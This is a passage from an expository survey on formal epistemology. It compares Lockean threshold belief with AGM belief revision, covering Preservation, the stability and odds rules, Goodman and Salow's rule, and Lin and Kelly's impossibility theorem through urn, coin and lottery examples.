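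The agreement with AGM is guaranteed only when E is compatible with what she believes. For example, a ball is drawn from an urn with 97 yellow balls, one red, one green and one blue, and the threshold is 0.6. The observer believes "yellow" and what follows from it, so her beliefs are closed and consistent. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, each of the other colours has probability 1/3. She then believes "not red", "not green" and "not blue", each with probability 2/3, and together these contradict what she has just learned.

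The paper also offers 0.618 as a reply to the complaint that only 1/2 and 1 are non-arbitrary thresholds. But someone whose beliefs aren't closed needs a threshold above 0.618 to be sure of obeying Very Weak Preservation, while agreement with AGM is guaranteed only at 0.618 or below. And a lower limit of 0.618 does not help anyone choose between 0.7 and 0.95.

### Losing a belief to evidence that doesn't contradict it

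The best argument for Preservation comes from how people use disjunctions. Someone who believes that the butler or the gardener did it, and who then learns that the butler didn't, should conclude that the gardener did. If she gave up the disjunction instead, it is hard to see what use it was to her. The observer of the ten objects seems to make this mistake. She believes "black or a circle" and learns "not black", but doesn't conclude "circle".

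On the Lockean view, learning "red" is evidence against "black or a circle", though the two are consistent. Most of the objects that made the disjunction probable were black, and learning "red" rules them out. The paper compares this with a principle from the philosopher John Hawthorne (not the James Hawthorne of System O) that a person comes to know something by deduction only if she still knows the premises throughout the deduction. The butler case is different if, say, a reliable witness saw one of the two men leave the room. Then the disjunction is still probable after the butler is cleared, and a Lockean will also conclude that the gardener did it.

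Several examples suggest that Preservation is too strong. In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow discuss someone who will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, an observer can believe that heads will come within seven tosses, since the probability is 127/128, or about 0.992. Suppose she then learns that the first six tosses landed tails. This is compatible with her belief, because the seventh toss might land heads. By Preservation, she should still believe that heads will come within seven tosses, and so that the next toss of a fair coin will land heads.

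A defender of Preservation could say that she shouldn't have believed this. The stability rule with a threshold of 1/2 implies that she shouldn't have. The probability that heads first comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the probability that it comes later is also 1/2ⁿ, so "heads will come within n tosses" is never stable. If she asks on which toss heads will come, the rule doesn't let her believe even that it will come within a million tosses. Goodman and Salow reject this as too sceptical.

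The other main example is about evidence that builds up gradually. A bag contains either five red and five black balls, or six red and four black. Someone draws balls at random and puts each one back. If she can ever come to believe that the bag has six red balls, there must be some red draw after which she first believes it. Suppose the next ball is black. Her belief didn't rule this out, because a bag with six red balls yields a black ball 40 per cent of the time. But one red and one black draw together are slightly more likely from a bag with five of each, so her evidence for six red balls is now weaker than it was before the red draw, when she didn't yet believe it.

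For instance, suppose her threshold is 0.85 and she first thinks the two bags equally likely. After nine red draws in a row, her credence that the bag has six red balls is 0.838, and after a tenth it is 0.861, so she forms the belief. If the eleventh ball is black, her credence falls to 0.832. If she follows Preservation, she keeps the belief. But if the black ball had come tenth and the last red ball eleventh, she would never have formed it, though she would have drawn the same balls.

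Another proposed counterexample, which Goodman and Salow adapt from Stalnaker, is less persuasive. Anna believes that Giuseppe speaks only Italian, and that Georges and Erik speak only French. On Tuesday she learns that Giuseppe and Georges speak the same language. She no longer has a view on which language it is, but she still believes that Erik speaks French. On Wednesday she learns that Giuseppe and Erik also speak the same language, so all three do. It seems natural for her to have no view on which language they share, and so to lose her belief about Erik, though what she learned was compatible with it.

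But Anna could reason that if all three speak French, she was wrong only about Giuseppe, whereas if they all speak Italian, she was wrong about two people, and so keep her belief about Erik. Oddly, the natural verdict also implies that she would have lost this belief if she had learned on Wednesday that Giuseppe and Erik speak *different* languages, because it would again have been unclear who speaks what. Losing the belief in both cases violates Negation Rationality, which every threshold relation obeys.

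The coin and bag examples don't have this problem. They rely only on the assumption that people can rationally believe things they aren't certain of, based on gradually accumulating evidence. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to reject Preservation as a general rule. AGM is safer as an account of certainties, since Gärdenfors showed that at a threshold of 1, Lockean revision satisfies all six postulates for any E with positive probability.

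### Is Lockean learning only deduction?

*Two Approaches to Belief Revision* reports that Genin and Kevin Kelly object to Lockean revision because it satisfies Inclusion, which means that anything a Lockean comes to believe on learning E could have been deduced from E and her old beliefs. Her credences then seem to play no essential part in learning, which is awkward for a theory meant to explain how people learn from evidence that falls short of proof.

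The paper's reply is that E can also undermine the old beliefs that the deduction needs. For example, a doctor with a threshold of 0.95 assigns probability 0.1 to her patient having an infection. The test detects 95 per cent of infections. It gives a false positive for 0.5 per cent of healthy patients in one version of the case and for 5 per cent in the other.

| False positives | "Negative, or infected" before the test | "Infected" after a positive result |
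|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.996 | 0.955 |
| 5 per cent | 0.955 | 0.68 |

In both versions she believes beforehand that the test will be negative or the patient is infected. Together with a positive result, this disjunction entails that the patient is infected. But her credence in the disjunction stays high enough for belief after a positive result only with the more accurate test, so only then should she conclude that the patient is infected.

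This reply shows that Lockean learning is more than deduction, but the objection still applies to the beliefs an agent gains, since she comes to believe X on learning E only if she already believed ¬E∨X. A Lockean may welcome this. Learning E never raises the credence of ¬E∨X and usually lowers it, so it would be surprising if learning E led someone to believe ¬E∨X.

### Believing the most probable answers

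Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, propose a rule that gives closed beliefs without requiring them to be stable. Like the odds rule, it starts from a question with a list of possible answers. A person rules out an answer exactly when the answers more probable than it, given her evidence, have a total probability of at least t. She then believes whatever follows from her evidence and the claim that one of the remaining answers is true.

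In the urn with 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls, red alone falls short of the threshold of 0.6, but red or green has a probability of 0.75, so the observer believes "not blue". Her beliefs are closed and consistent, and each has a credence of at least t. The odds rule doesn't guarantee that level of credence. Bayesian statisticians use the same method when they summarise a probability distribution by its region of highest density.

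The rule doesn't satisfy Preservation. If the observer learns "not red", green has a probability of only 0.57, so she has to leave blue open too and gives up "not blue". But she never loses a belief by learning something she already believes. What she learns rules out none of the answers she had left open, and their total probability can only rise, so she never needs to add any.

Learning something she already believed can give her new beliefs, however, contrary to Inclusion. In the example of the coin, with a threshold of 0.99, she believes that heads will come within seven tosses. Suppose she doesn't watch, and a friend tells her afterwards that it did. The probability that it came within six is now 126/127, or about 0.992, up from 0.984, so she believes this too. Goodman and Salow think this is right. She had only inferred that heads would come within seven tosses, and now she has it as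 evidence, so her evidence is stronger and she can infer more.

A Lockean with the same threshold also comes to believe "within six", but she doesn't violate Inclusion. She already believed that heads would not come on exactly the seventh toss, which also has a probability of 127/128. So before her friend spoke, she believed "within seven" and "not on the seventh" but not "within six". Goodman and Salow find this combination implausible. Under their rule it doesn't arise, because she doesn't believe "not on the seventh" until she hears from her friend.

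Goodman and Salow compare theories of belief revision using five principles. In the table, "reverses" means someone goes from believing something to believing its negation. The columns for the stability rule, the odds rule and Goodman and Salow's rule assume that what she learns only rules out answers to her question.

| | AGM | Stability rule | Odds rule | Goodman and Salow | Lockean revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
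| Learning something compatible with her beliefs, she loses none | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Learning something compatible with her beliefs, she reverses none | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Learning something she believes, she gains none | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Learning something she believes, she loses none | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Learning something she believes, she reverses none | yes | yes | yes | yes | if t is above 0.618 |

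On these principles, Goodman and Salow's rule lies between Lockean revision and AGM in strength. But Lockean revision satisfies Inclusion, which their rule violates, so it is not the weakest of the three in every respect.

The rule obeys fewer principles when evidence bears on the question without simply ruling out answers. Suppose a deck of cards is ordinary with probability 0.9, and otherwise consists of 52 aces of spades. The question is whether the deck is ordinary, and the threshold is 0.85, so the observer believes that it is. Then she draws the ace of spades. Ordinary decks contain this card, so drawing it is compatible with her belief, but the probability of the trick deck rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/52), or about 0.852. She now believes the deck is a trick one, so she has reversed a belief after learning something compatible with it.

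Reversing her belief that the deck is ordinary seems reasonable, but Preservation would require her to keep it at a credence of about 0.15. The case depends, though, on which question she is asking. If she also asks whether she will draw the ace of spades, the answer "ordinary deck, some other card" has a probability of 0.88, so she believes beforehand that she won't draw it. Preservation then doesn't apply, because the draw contradicts one of her beliefs. If she asks which deck it is and exactly which card she will draw, she has no opinion even on whether the deck is ordinary, because the ordinary-deck possibility is divided into 52 equally probable answers. Goodman and Salow suggest that the relevant question is usually the one under discussion in a conversation, so mentioning a possible discovery can change which beliefs we ascribe to someone.

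Goodman and Salow also consider examples in which a person seems to lose a belief by learning something she already believed. An atom of a radioactive isotope takes a year to decay on average. It is natural for her to believe that a new atom won't decay in the next minute but will decay within, say, ten years. A minute later the atom is still there, as she expected. If her beliefs about its remaining lifetime are the same as before, she now believes that it will decay within ten years of *this* moment, and no longer that it will decay within ten years of its creation. They represent this by letting the question, roughly "how much longer will it last?", change as time passes. One could reply that she lost the belief because her question changed, not because she learned something she already believed.

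### Closed beliefs and smaller changes

Another approach is to keep the threshold and determine when the resulting beliefs are deductively closed. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* for finitely many possibilities, each with positive probability. Credences have a step at a possibility if some possibilities are less probable than it and it is more probable than all of those together. Some threshold between 1/2 and 1 gives deductively closed beliefs that include more than certainties if and only if the credences have a step.

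The urn with 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls has one step, at green, because 33 is more than 25. The corresponding belief is "red or green", which has a credence of 0.75. If the threshold is above 0.67 and at most 0.75, the observer believes only this and what follows from it. At 0.67 or below, she also believes "not green", and her beliefs are no longer closed.

Flaminio and colleagues also show how demanding closure is. If a person's strongest belief leaves n possibilities open, each of them must be more probable than everything she rules out, so her credence in that belief must be above n/(n + 1). Someone who leaves nine possibilities open must be more than 90 per cent confident that one of them is true. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues make the link with Leitgeb's theory explicit in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (2026), where the steps correspond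 exactly to the propositions with probability below 1 that are stable at a threshold of 1/2.

The 2025 paper also proposes a gentler way to revise beliefs, called minimal revision. Conditionalisation raises the credence of what a person learns to 1, which is more than she needs to believe it. Under minimal revision, her credences don't change if she already believes what she learns. If she doesn't, she raises its credence to exactly t. She multiplies the credences of the possibilities in which it is true by one factor and those of the others by another, so that the total is still 1. This is a case of Richard Jeffrey's rule for learning from uncertain evidence. Of all the ways to raise the credence to t, it departs least from her old credences, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

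By design, a person who revises in this way never loses a belief by learning something she already believes. But her beliefs can become inconsistent, as in the example urn with a threshold of 0.6. When the credence of "not red" rises from 0.58 to 0.6, the credences become 0.4 for red, about 0.34 for green and 0.26 for blue. The observer adds the belief "not red" and keeps "not green" and "not blue", which now have credences of about 0.66 and 0.74. One of these three beliefs must be false. With Lockean revision, she would have lost "not green" and "not blue" and remained consistent.

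Minimal revision satisfies the same three postulates as Lockean revision (Success, Inclusion and Extensionality) and can violate the other three. If an agent learns something she didn't already believe, and her revised beliefs are closed under logical consequence, she keeps only the old beliefs that follow from what she learned. This is because her strongest belief must entail what she learned, and if it ruled out anything more, her credence in it would be below the threshold t and she wouldn't believe it.

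At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the observer of the same urn believes "not blue". When minimal revision raises "not red" to 0.75, "not blue" drops to about 0.68, so she gives it up and believes only "not red" and what follows from it. An AGM revision would have led her to believe "green". The 2026 paper has the person ignore some information altogether when revising on it would not give closed beliefs. This is a strange way to treat evidence that she has no reason to doubt.

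Minimal revision suits hearsay better than observation. Someone who sees that the ball isn't red has no reason to stop at a credence of 0.6, as minimal revision requires. Minimal revision also leaves her credence unchanged when she sees for herself something she already believed at 0.6.

### Supposing without learning

The Ramsey test explains conditional belief by what a person would believe on learning the condition. But people can also suppose things they don't expect to learn, and English has two ways of doing so. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because they know someone shot him. Many of them reject "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have".

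Conditionalisation fits the first sentence. Suppose someone has credence 0.95 that Oswald shot Kennedy, with nobody else standing by to do it, and 0.05 that someone else did. Given that Oswald didn't, the probability that someone else did is 1. The second sentence calls for imaging, which moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the most similar remaining one. The 0.95 then goes to a possibility in which nobody shoots Kennedy, so the probability that someone else does is still 0.05.

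A note in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* credits Eva with the suggestion of combining the Lockean threshold with imaging. In 2022, Eva, Shear and Fitelson used a version of the Lockean thesis to compare theories of supposition for credences with theories for beliefs without numbers. For beliefs without numbers, they paired AGM revision with the first kind of supposition, and Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon's theory of update with the second. They argued that conditionalisation is the probabilistic counterpart of revision, and imaging that of update. The threshold relation uses conditionalisation, so it gives the wrong verdict on "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have". At a threshold of 0.9, someone with these credences accepts "if Oswald didn't, someone else did" but, by imaging, disbelieves that someone else would have.

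## Why reasoning by cases and keeping beliefs conflict

Someone who has both credences and beliefs can work out what to believe on learning E in two ways. She can conditionalise on E and apply her acceptance rule to the new credences, or she can revise her old beliefs directly, without using her credences, by a method such as AGM. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, say that an acceptance rule tracks conditionalisation if both ways lead to the same beliefs for all credences and every E with prior probability above 0.

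If belief revision tracked conditionalisation, beliefs would be useful in their own right. A person could settle her beliefs and her plans for revising them, forget her credences, and still end up believing what conditionalisation would have led her to believe. Any acceptance rule tracks conditionalisation trivially if revising just means going back to the credences and conditionalising, so the question is whether a method of revision can match conditionalisation without consulting the probabilities each time.

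### The impossibility theorem

Lin and Kelly call an acceptance rule sensible if it meets four conditions, and they prove that AGM revision cannot track conditionalisation under any such rule. The theorem applies to questions with at least three possible answers and assumes that beliefs are closed under logical consequence.

- It is consistent, so nobody who follows it believes a contradiction.
- It is not sceptical. For each answer there is a whole region of credences, and not just a few scattered points, in which a person believes that answer. This excludes a threshold of 1.
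- It is not opinionated. There is also a region in which her strongest belief leaves more than one answer open. This excludes the rule of always believing the most probable answer.
- It is "corner-monotone". If she believes an answer, she would still believe it if her credence in it were higher and the ratios between the other answers were the same.

Beyond these conditions, the proof uses only two of the AGM postulates, Inclusion and Preservation. Preservation is Rational Monotony applied to a person's present beliefs. Inclusion amounts to reasoning by cases, the rule that if she would believe X on learning E, and also on learning ¬E, she should believe X now. Suppose that Inclusion holds and that she would believe X either way. Then she must already believe both ¬E∨X and E∨X, which together entail X. Conversely, as we saw with System O, if she would believe X on learning E, reasoning by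 cases implies that she should already believe ¬E∨X, which is what Inclusion requires.

### The conflict in an urn

The urn with 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls shows how the two principles conflict. Suppose that when only two colours remain possible, the observer believes the ball is a particular colour only if that colour's probability is at least 0.6.

| On learning | Colours left | Probability of the likelier colour | Her belief |
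|---|---|---|---|
| not green | red, blue | 0.63 | red |
| not blue | red, green | 0.56 | no opinion |
| not red | green, blue | 0.57 | no opinion |

1. On learning "not green" she would believe "red", and therefore "not blue". On learning "green" she would also believe "not blue". Reasoning by cases, she should believe "not blue" now.
2. She cannot believe "red" now. If she did, Rational Monotony would have her keep that belief on learning "not blue", but she would then have no opinion between red and green.
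3. Since she doesn't believe "red", learning "not red" is compatible with her beliefs. By Rational Monotony, "not blue" should survive it. But she would then have no opinion between green and blue.

The argument never conjoins two beliefs, so giving up And does not avoid the conflict. Step 2 needs only Cautious Monotony, because she already believes "not blue". Anyone who accepts the verdicts in the table and keeps Cautious Monotony must therefore give up either reasoning by cases or the stronger rule used in step 3.

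The conflict arises because small differences in probability can add up. AGM revision ranks possibilities by plausibility and allows ties. If red ties with green and green ties with blue, then red ties with blue. Closeness in probability doesn't carry over this way. Red is 1.27 times as probable as green, and green is 1.32 times as probable as blue. Neither ratio reaches 1.5, the odds that correspond to a probability of 0.6, but red is 1.68 times as probable as blue.

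Changing the standard of 0.6 doesn't help. The three steps show that if red beats blue and green does not, then red must beat green. Take an urn with 84 red, 82 green and 55 blue balls. Given that the ball is red or blue, red has a probability of 0.604, which meets the standard. Given that it is green or blue, green has a probability of 0.599, which does not. So on learning "not blue", the observer must believe "red", though its probability is then only 0.506. By tracking, what she believes after learning this depends only on her credences at that point, so she must believe "red" whenever red and green are in the ratio 84 to 82, however many blue balls there were. For any unequal numbers of red and green balls, we can find a number of blue ones that forces a belief in the same way, using a larger urn with the same ratio of red to green if necessary. So she can suspend judgement between red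 and green only if their numbers are exactly equal.

Lin and Kelly's proof also covers rules with different standards for different answers. For each pair of answers, a person can leave both open at no more than one ratio of their probabilities. Lin and Kelly use this to show that the rule is opinionated over the whole question, which the definition of "sensible" excludes.

### What each approach gives up

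| | And | Or for exclusive cases | Or in general | Rational Monotony | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold relation | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Odds rule | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stability rule | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Goodman and Salow's rule | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| AGM with an ordering | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In this urn, under both the threshold relation and the odds rule, the observer can believe "not blue" and then lose that belief on learning "not red". Under the stability rule with a threshold of 0.6, she can never believe "not blue". The threshold relation tracks only trivially. The odds rule does better because the observer can revise her beliefs using only the ordering of the colours.

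Goodman and Salow help explain the differences by separating two relations that AGM treats as one. One possibility can be more normal than another, but not by enough to rule it out. They prove that Preservation holds if all differences in normality are big enough, any two possibilities are comparable, and evidence never changes the comparisons. The odds rule drops the first assumption. For example, green is more probable than blue, but not by enough to rule blue out.

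Lin and Kelly show that new problems arise if we keep the threshold and add whatever follows from the resulting beliefs. Suppose that three lottery tickets have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of winning, and the threshold is 3/4. A person believes that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and so, by closure, that ticket 1 will win. Then she learns that ticket 3 cannot win. The probability that ticket 1 will win rises to 2/3, while the probability that ticket 2 will lose falls from 3/4 to 2/3. Both are now below the threshold, so she stops believing that ticket 1 will win because of evidence in its favour.

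A higher threshold for disjunctions than for single tickets prevents this, but then reasoning by cases can fail. Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for disjunctions and 0.6 for single tickets, and the three tickets have chances of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If she learns that ticket 3 will win, she believes that ticket 2 will lose. If she learns that ticket 3 will lose, ticket 1 has a probability of about 0.65, so she believes that ticket 1 will win and ticket 2 will lose. But before she learns either, she doesn't believe that ticket 2 will lose, because this means "ticket 1 or ticket 3 will win", a disjunction with a probability of only 0.70. With three or more tickets, every choice of thresholds below 1 has one of these two defects.

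The odds rule avoids both, but it allows belief in something improbable. In *Comparing the Theories*, a reply to Lin and Kelly, Leitgeb (2012) rejects this, arguing that nobody can count as believing a proposition she considers at least as likely to be false as true. He also objects that Lin and Kelly need a separate odds threshold for each ordered pair of possibilities (56 numbers for eight possibilities) if their orderings are to have the full variety that System P allows. This objection is weaker, since a single ratio for all pairs already yields System P and tracking.

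### Keeping AGM and giving up tracking

Leitgeb points out that half of tracking holds for the AGM revision he builds from the chain of stable propositions. Whatever a person believes after revising directly, she would also believe if she conditionalised and then applied the stability rule. The reverse can fail. In the urn with 40 red, 35 green and 25 blue balls, a person who learns "not blue" comes to believe "red" if she conditionalises first, but not if she revises directly.

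He isn't worried by this, because he is willing to drop the requirement that a person believe as much as stability permits. Without that requirement, her revised beliefs remain stable through any sequence of consistent evidence. But they depend on her initial credences and the evidence she has received since, not just on her present credences. Suppose one person knew from the start that the urn held only 40 red and 35 green balls, and another has just learned that the ball is not blue. Both have credence 0.53 in "red", but one may believe it while the other does not. Someone who thinks beliefs should reflect how probable things are now will find this difference hard to justify.

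In 2022 Mierzewski found another way to connect AGM with conditionalisation. He starts from a person's beliefs and the ordering behind her revisions, and considers the credence functions that would yield them by the stability rule. He picks the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as her beliefs allow. If she conditionalises this function and applies the stability rule again, the result is always an AGM revision.

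For example, suppose she takes red and green to be equally plausible and blue to be less plausible, so that she believes "not blue". If she believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.6, the most even credences that fit are those for an urn with three red, three green and two blue balls. On learning "not green" she believes "red", and on learning "not red" she believes "green", each with probability 3/5. On learning "not blue" she has no opinion, because red and green are equally probable. All three results agree with her ordering. The construction works because equally plausible possibilities receive equal probabilities, which remain equal when a third possibility is ruled out. Leitgeb had noted the same exception to the failure of tracking.

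This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires agreement for all credences, not just those chosen to fit the beliefs. Mierzewski's result lets us interpret someone who revises by AGM as if she were conditionalising. It doesn't much help the observer who has counted 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls, since she already has credences and no reason to replace them with more even ones.

### Accepting now what any answer would bring

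Lin and Kelly compare reasoning by cases to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that a person's present opinions should agree with the opinions she expects to have later. They also defend reasoning by cases on practical grounds, since people often justify a policy by arguing that it will achieve its aim whether or not some uncertain event happens. If reasoning by cases fails, a person might not accept now that the policy will work, even though she would accept it on learning that the event will happen and also on learning that it won't.

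Probability theory supports reasoning by cases when the cases are exclusive, because a person's credence in X is an average of her credences in X given each case. Some experts accept credences that obey the addition law only for finitely many propositions, and for these the averaging can fail when there are infinitely many cases. Mierzewski suggests a loose analogy with the stability rule, under which belief behaves similarly with just two cases.

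The principle is less plausible when the cases overlap. In the earlier urn with 50 red, 25 green and 25 blue balls, Or requires the observer to believe "red" at a credence of only 0.5, even though she might not learn "not blue" or "not green". The odds rule still satisfies Or here, because with a threshold ratio of 1.5 she believes "red" before learning anything.

Goodman and Salow's rule violates reasoning by cases even when the cases are exclusive. In their example, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the observer at first leaves open that this will happen on the seventh toss. If she learns that it happened within seven tosses, she concludes that it happened within six. If she learns that it took more than seven, she also rules out the seventh. A Lockean, who doesn't need closure, believes from the start that it won't happen on the seventh toss, and so keeps reasoning by cases.

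### Keeping beliefs that the evidence does not contradict

The case for Rational Monotony rests partly on its use elsewhere. Leitgeb observes that it holds in AGM, Lehmann and Magidor's nonmonotonic logic, and the standard logics of counterfactual conditionals. The orderings behind it, in which any two possibilities are comparable and ties are transitive, are also common in decision theory and social choice theory. Leitgeb also asks what rule for denied conditionals Lin and Kelly would use instead of Rational Monotony. These are reasons to want the rule, but ordering possibilities by whether one is *much* more probable than another need not work like ordering them by preference.

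Lin and Kelly's main counterexample concerns two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows a set of car keys and a driving licence. Havit does nothing, but it is slightly more likely that he owns a Ford than that neither of them does. Credences of 0.70 for Nogot, 0.18 for Havit and 0.12 for nobody fit this description. With an odds threshold of 5, a person rules out "nobody" and believes that one of the two owns a Ford. Then she learns that Nogot doesn't. Her credence that somebody does drops from 0.88 to 0.60, and it seems reasonable for her to give up the belief, since the evidence about Nogot was her main reason for it.

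The case resembles Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. If Havit does own a Ford, her original belief was justified and true, but it wasn't knowledge, because it depended on a mistake about Nogot. Lin and Kelly hold that any theory of rational belief that can represent this situation must violate Preservation.

Leitgeb finds such examples unconvincing, and this one depends on the debatable detail that the agent believes somebody owns a Ford without believing that Nogot does. Under the stability rule with a threshold of 1/2, she believes that Nogot does, because 0.70 is more than the remaining 0.30. Learning that he doesn't then contradicts one of her beliefs, so Preservation doesn't apply. With a threshold of 0.75, she believes neither claim. Spohn, in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, defends the AGM postulates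 more generally by explaining apparent counterexamples through the pragmatics of how people describe changes of belief.

Goodman and Salow's example is harder to explain away. A bag of ten balls contains either five or six red ones. At a threshold of 0.85, a person who draws ten red balls in a row can believe that the bag holds six, but she loses this belief if the next ball is black. If she asks only which bag it is, the stability rule gives the same result. The rule protects her belief from future draws only if her question includes them. If she also asks about the next draw, she must see 15 red balls in a row before she believes that the bag holds six. If she asks about the next ten draws, she must see 60, because the belief must survive even ten black balls. The wait grows with the number of future draws she asks about, and if she sets no limit on that number, she will never believe that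 the bag holds six.
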